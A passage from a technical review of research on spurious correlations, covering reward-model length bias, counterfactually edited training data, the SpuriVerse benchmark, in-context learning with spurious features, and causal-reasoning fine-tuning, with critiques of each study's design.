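Crome did best after the adjustment, but its answers were almost as long as those from ordinary training. ODIN cut length by nearly half and lost many more comparisons, even after the adjustment. Long answers sometimes contain more useful information, so removing the reward for length may also remove some of the reward for content.

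### What the theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that editing only causal attributes can be enough, even with a very large number of unknown spurious ones. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on causal attributes, taken singly or in pairs, and only a few of these terms matter.
- Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.
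- Each edit reverses exactly one causal attribute and leaves everything else as it was.

The argument also assumes that the learner is given the exact difference in true reward for every edited pair. The learner then picks the set of weights with the smallest total size among those that fit these differences.

With *k* causal attributes, *ℓ* spurious ones and *m* edited pairs, the number of spurious attributes affects the error bound only through the term √(log(*k* + *ℓ*)/*m*), which grows very slowly with *ℓ*. If there are five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 raises this term by only 41%.

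The proof depends heavily on the learner's preference for small weights. Under the assumptions, the two answers in an edited pair have the same spurious attributes, so a weight on length alone doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The pairs contain no evidence against that weight, and the learner sets it to zero only because zero is the smallest value. A real reward model also trains on the original preferences, where longer answers may win more often, which would favor a nonzero weight.

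Real text violates the third assumption, since adding an explanation makes an answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper and add ties partly for that reason, but the theorem leaves ties out. The edit that removed an explanation to make an answer less clear violates the fourth assumption, because it also changed the answer's completeness. The first is unrealistic too, because an answer can be partly accurate. Srivastava and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and say the theorem indicates how Crome might work, without guaranteeing anything about real models.

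### Naming spurious features or causal ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues have to know which features to discourage, so a reward model can keep any bias they didn't think of. Lists were a doubtful choice of feature to discourage, because people preferred the lists in the test pairs. Lowering the score for lists therefore made the model's scores match people's preferences less often.

Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it does need a list of causal ones, which Gemini can get wrong. Gemini correctly listed format as causal for the question about global warming, since the user had asked for a table. If it also listed format for questions where layout doesn't matter, the edits would strengthen the preference for list formatting that Crome is supposed to remove.

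Accuracy on RewardBench was clearly lower when Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini's list of attributes with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. But this is a poor test of naming biases in advance, because the edits seem to have trained the model to respond to those features instead of ignoring them.

The two methods also require very different numbers of rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed about 4,000 to cover all five features. Ten rewrites for each of Crome's 60,000 original pairs come to 600,000, before the checks.

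No published test seems to compare the two on the same reward model and measures, but a developer could combine them. The developer could train the model on Crome's edits, then test it for known biases with pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. If the model still preferred longer answers more often than people did, the developer could add ties between equally good answers of different lengths to the training data.

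## Testing whether the effect extends beyond the pairs shown

Pairs of film reviews in a prompt raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on Amazon reviews. Consistency training on one cue weakened the influence of several others, and Crome beat RRM on alterations that Crome had not trained on. All three results are about *transfer*, an effect on inputs that the pairs did not contain, but they support different claims because the Amazon test changed the kind of text, while the other two changed the spurious feature.

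### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a prompt contains pairs of film reviews that separate opinion from genre. Their effect could extend to four kinds of input.

| Transfer to | Example of a test | What the pairs must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Praised horror films | The test reviews and any edits of them |
| A new domain | Praised horror novels | All book reviews |
| A new spurious feature | Good reviews of a director who mostly gets bad ones | Any mention of directors |
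| A new task | Inference items where word overlap suggests the wrong label | The whole inference task |

A model can pass the first two tests by learning to ignore genre, but the third requires it to ignore a feature it hasn't been shown, the director. The pairs must not mention directors at all, because a pair whose label flips while the director stays the same would also be evidence that the director doesn't determine the label.

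A fair test of any of these claims needs some comparisons:

- *The same number of unpaired examples.* Six pairs contain 12 reviews, so the right comparison is with 12 separate reviews.
- *The same balance of labels.* Otherwise a gain may come from having equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.
- *Features held out by type.* If the pairs vary "horror" and the test varies "slasher", the test still concerns genre.
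- *Results on ordinary items.* A model that learns to answer "positive" for every horror film will do well on praised horror films and badly on the rest.

The wording of the edits also needs to be checked. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of changing a patient's gender in a prompt. A model may react differently to adding "patient gender: male" than to changing the pronouns. The paper therefore argues that any such test measures the feature and its wording together. Testing several wordings of each edit, along with an edit that changes only the wording, would help to separate them.

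### The same amount of ordinary data

The early evidence on transfer to a new domain was discouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on three sets of inference items:

- 1,700 original SNLI items;
- the same originals plus Kaushik and colleagues' edits of them, 8,300 items in total;
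- 8,300 ordinary SNLI items.

They then tested the models on MNLI, whose texts come from ten sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but the resulting model did no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary items.

One likely reason is that an edited item repeats most of the original. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if editing an item takes workers about as long as writing a new one.

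On one test, the models trained with edits did worse than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation word but leaves the correct label unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

### What the editors left alone

A year later, Nitish Joshi and He He looked for the cause in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their example, the premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

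If every editor changes the verb, the number of children looks irrelevant, like the slow first hour in the edited film reviews. Joshi and He show mathematically that a simple linear model treats such an unedited causal feature exactly like a spurious one. If the edits cover too few causal features, the model can make larger errors than one trained without edits.

To test this on real data, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference edits by type. "Lexical" edits replace a few words with others of the same grammatical kind, "insertion" edits only add words, and "phrase" edits replace short phrases. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary items. The figures are the percentage of edited items answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

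| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number words | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on new lexical edits by 4.5 points but lowered it on the other five types by an average of 4.7 points. Similarly, training on insertion edits raised accuracy on new insertion edits by 4.4 points but lowered it on the other types by an average of 6.4. Phrase edits are the exception, probably because replacing a phrase can involve almost any kind of change.

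The pattern is weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. There, training with lexical edits improved accuracy on all four other types of edit tested, by between 1.7 and 11.8 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the ordinary examples may have kept the model from focusing on the edited words.

These experiments held out types of causal edit, not types of spurious feature. They show that a model can learn to respond to too few types of causal edit, which is a different failure from continuing to use genre.

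The edits also strengthened one spurious correlation, since items with a negation word in the hypothesis were even more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI items where a negation word points to the wrong label, training with edits gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the same number of ordinary items. Neither kind of training data helped with word overlap, and accuracy on HANS items that are not entailments stayed below 10%.

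The size of the training set may explain why some studies find a benefit and others don't. Edits led to better results on MNLI than ordinary data when there were fewer than about 2,000 inference examples, but worse results when there were more. The effect also depends on the base model. In one comparison, edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

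A prompt with a dozen demonstrations is much closer in size to the small training sets, which favours pairs. But current language models have seen far more text than RoBERTa, so they may have less to learn from the edits.

### Misleading cues in photographs

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a benchmark for vision-language models that allows a broader test of unseen spurious features. It covers 124 spurious features, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene, or ski poles carried by someone who is walking.

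Yang and colleagues began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that a misleading cue might explain. For each error, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without. Yang and colleagues kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

They first tried a prompt that warned the model that the image might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering. Accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama 3.2 11B, and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. GPT-4o started low partly because the photographs came from its own mistakes. Guessing would give 40.7%, so the models still made many errors with the warning. The warning changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 2 points.

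Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the two open models on some of the cues and tested them on photographs with other cues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
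| Photographs with cues | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

The generated images improved accuracy on unseen cues by about 40 points. The same number of ordinary questions had little effect, so the gain does not come simply from more training data.

The held-out cues may not be very different from the training cues, though. Yang and colleagues group the 124 cues into six categories, but 70% of the cues fall into two of them (objects that often appear together, and objects that dominate the scene). Most held-out cues are therefore very similar to cues in the training set. Holding out a whole category would be a stricter test.

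The models may also have learned a new shortcut. In every generated training image, the answer the cue suggests is wrong, so a model can do well by avoiding that answer. Doing so would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the suggested answer is usually right, and accuracy on those questions fell by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to training that discourages shortcuts, which normally account for part of the models' accuracy.

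The generated images without the cue could help decide between these explanations. Each has the same question and correct answer as an image with the cue, so the two form an approximate label-preserving pair. Yang and colleagues used the images without the cue to select the cues but not to train the models. If accuracy on ordinary questions recovered after training on both images in each pair, the "avoid the obvious answer" rule would be the more likely cause.

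Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 38.4 points on questions with misleading cues and lowered it by 16.6 points on ordinary ones, so it improves average accuracy only if more than 30% of questions contain such a cue. For the warning, that threshold is about 2%. A warning is therefore the better choice for most collections of questions, even though fine-tuning corrects many more of the errors.

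### From one spurious feature to many

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a model can learn a general method for ignoring spurious features in its demonstrations. They trained a transformer with 80 million parameters from scratch. Each prompt contained up to 512 photographs of birds, converted into lists of numbers and labelled "land bird" or "waterbird". In 90% of the demonstrations, the background matched the bird.

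With ordinary training, the model memorised the task and ignored its demonstrations. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was about the same with two demonstrations as with 512. Harutyunyan and colleagues made two changes:

1. They shuffled the positions of the numbers differently in each prompt, using the same shuffle for all photographs in that prompt. The model then had to work out from the demonstrations which numbers mattered.
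2. They asked about new photographs in which the background no longer predicted the bird, so using the background stopped paying off.

The new model beat two standard training methods on the hardest combination at almost every number of demonstrations. It also handled new tasks with no spurious feature, distinguishing pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 demonstrations.

But the model could not handle other spurious features. When it had to classify the background, with the type of bird as the spurious feature, its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% on the hardest combination of the two. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried making the background much more prominent in the numbers representing each photograph. The model then got every photograph right when the background matched the bird and every one wrong when it didn't. It had apparently learned to ignore one particular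 kind of background rather than to look for spurious features in general.

They next built millions of tasks, each using photographs from two of 191 categories of living things. For 10% of the photographs in each category, they replaced up to 199 of each photograph's 768 numbers with those of a photograph from the other category. The affected numbers therefore predicted the label well but not reliably, and which numbers were affected varied from task to task.

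A model trained on these tasks showed almost no sign of relying on the spurious numbers, even with categories it had never seen. It also did about as well on the bird-and-background task as the model trained specifically for it, although both the task and the spurious feature were new. However, it failed completely with the most prominent backgrounds, and its accuracy held up only until the added background signal reached about 40% of the strength used in that test.

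### Variety or number?

In the bird experiments, training on 2 million prompts about one background did not prepare the model for others, so a large number of pairs is not enough on its own. But the experiments don't establish that a model needs many different features more than it needs many pairs. The second training set was twice as large as the first and varied the categories as well as the spurious features, and the best version of the model also received labels for the spurious feature. Any of these differences could have contributed.

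The number of training images clearly mattered in SpuriVerse, which has ten generated images for every photograph. Llama reached 59.2% on unseen cues with the photographs and 80.0% with the generated images. Both sets cover the same training cues, so the variety of cues can't explain the difference, though the style of the images may explain some of it.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of cues in a training set of fixed size, filling the rest with ordinary questions. Accuracy on unseen cues rose as they added cues. But each cue came with ten images, so the number of counterexamples rose at the same rate.

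Joshi and He provide the cleanest evidence that variety helps. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types from one to six, and accuracy on MNLI rose. But their experiment varied the causal features that editors changed, so it does not establish whether a variety of spurious features would also help. A direct test could train one model on 800 label-preserving pairs covering 8 spurious features and another on 800 pairs covering 80, then compare the two on features that neither training set contains.

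### Placeholders in place of names

In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) also tested label-preserving pairs on new datasets. Yu fine-tuned models on CLadder, a dataset of questions about cause and effect. Each question appeared twice, once with ordinary words such as "husband" and "alarm" and once with placeholders such as X₂ and X₃. The questions supply the probabilities needed to answer them, so the names should not matter.

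Yu trained only on CLadder, then tested on CRASS, where the questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE, where they are about plausible causes and effects. The measure is accuracy with the names minus accuracy with the placeholders, in percentage points.

| Model | CRASS, before | CRASS, after | e-CARE, before | e-CARE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.0 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
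| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.4 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 22.4 |

The gap shrank by about a third on CRASS and barely changed on e-CARE. Pairing was important. On CLadder, Qwen2.5 7B started with a gap of 8.0 points. Training only on the versions with names widened it to 9.5, while training on both versions reduced it to 1.0, even without a loss that compared the two answers. The model trained on both versions saw more text, so the comparison was not quite even.

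The names are probably not a spurious feature in the new datasets. Choosing a plausible cause requires knowing what the words mean, and replacing them with placeholders removes some of that information. Even a model that reasoned perfectly would therefore show a gap between the original and placeholder versions. Yu is right that the correct answer doesn't change, but the question can still become impossible to solve. The small effect on e-CARE may therefore be weak evidence of how far the training carries over.

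The new behavior could also be quite narrow. Qwen2.5 14B was unreliable when the placeholders were "VAR_A" and "VAR_B", even though this changes only their style.

### Training on one half of a pair

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, made transfer harder by splitting each label-flipping pair between training and test. In one pair, the first question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The second asks whether the monsoon causes both to increase, and the answer is yes. A model that trains on the first question and copies that answer to the similar second one will be wrong.

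They also included groups of events for which the same two questions have the opposite answers, so the form of the question does not reveal the label. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures: one event causes the other two, the events form a chain, or two events cause the third. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

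| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually removed from the training loss | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Training on answers alone hardly helped, while adding a written explanation of the causal structure raised accuracy considerably. Wang and colleagues infer from the poor results without explanations that the model matches similar questions. But a model that consistently copied the answer from the other half of each pair would score 0%, and this one scored 52%. The model seems to have learned very little from the answers.

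The high scores are also hard to interpret. Every test question has a partner in the training data with the opposite answer, so a model could score 100% by recalling the partner's answer and reversing it. The training explanations also describe how the events are related, for instance that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and a model can use this to answer a different question about the same events. The test therefore measures transfer to new questions about familiar events. Holding out whole groups of events would show whether the model can judge events it has not seen in training.

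Wang and colleagues also added irrelevant text before the reasoning. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9.2 points for the model trained with the reasoning gradually removed, so even the better method left the model sensitive to irrelevant text.

None of these tests included demonstrations in the prompt, so the improvement came from the changed weights. The results suggest that adding a short explanation of why the answer changes to a pair in a prompt might help more than labels alone. Explanations also helped GPT-3 in tests by Si and colleagues, but nobody has established that they make the effect extend further beyond the pairs shown.

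### Competing evidence in one prompt

A pair's effect may also depend on what else the prompt contains. Xun (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Type Competition* using a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship in the data is the opposite of the real effect. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may recover less often than the others, even though the drug helps.

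Xun trained small language models from scratch on artificial systems of 5 to 12 variables. Each system has *observational* records, which list the values that occur when nobody interferes, and *interventional* records, which list the values that result when someone sets one variable, *X*, to a chosen value. The test question always asks what another variable, *Y*, will be if someone sets *X* to a given value. In every test system, *X* and *Y* move in opposite directions in the observational records, but raising *X* raises *Y*.

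Xun then kept one model's weights fixed and gave it four interventional records along with one, two or four observational ones. For the 37 systems where all three prompts produced usable answers, the table shows how often the model's answers rose with *X* (right), stayed almost level, or fell (reversed).

| Observational records | Right | Level | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
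| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

In at least five systems, the same weights gave the right direction with one observational record and the opposite direction with four. Prompt length does not explain the change. The model reversed the direction in 9 of 33 systems when the four records were genuine, but in 1 of 33 when Xun replaced all their values with zeros.

Xun concludes that the ability to use interventional records is in the weights and that the prompt switches it on or off. But raising *X* also raised *Y* in every training system, so the model may instead have answered "it rises" when no observational records contradicted this. Xun found such a bias on a set of textbook causal problems, where models usually predicted a rise even when the true effect was a fall.

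Another experiment varied the direction of the effect during training. A model trained only on interventional records learned to infer the direction from them. A model trained on both interventional and observational records barely favored either direction, so it had not learned to use the interventional records when observational ones were present. This makes it less clear that the original model had a hidden ability that the prompt could elicit.

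The models had 26 million parameters and took only symbols and numbers as input. A 930-million-parameter model trained on both kinds of record still reversed 14 of 44 systems, but nobody knows whether large commercial models would do the same.

A contrastive pair resembles an interventional record, because an editor changes one feature and reports whether the label changes, while ordinary reviews are more like observational records. In an ideal calculation, adding horror reviews that fit both the opinion rule and the genre rule does not weaken the evidence from a pair. Xun's results suggest that a real model might give such reviews too much weight, so a pair that works alone could stop working among many ordinary demonstrations.

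An easy test is to keep two contrastive pairs in a prompt, add 0, 4, 8 or 16 ordinary negative reviews of horror films, and measure the flip rate for genre each time. Removing the pairs and then repeating the measurement in the same conversation would show whether any of their effect remains.
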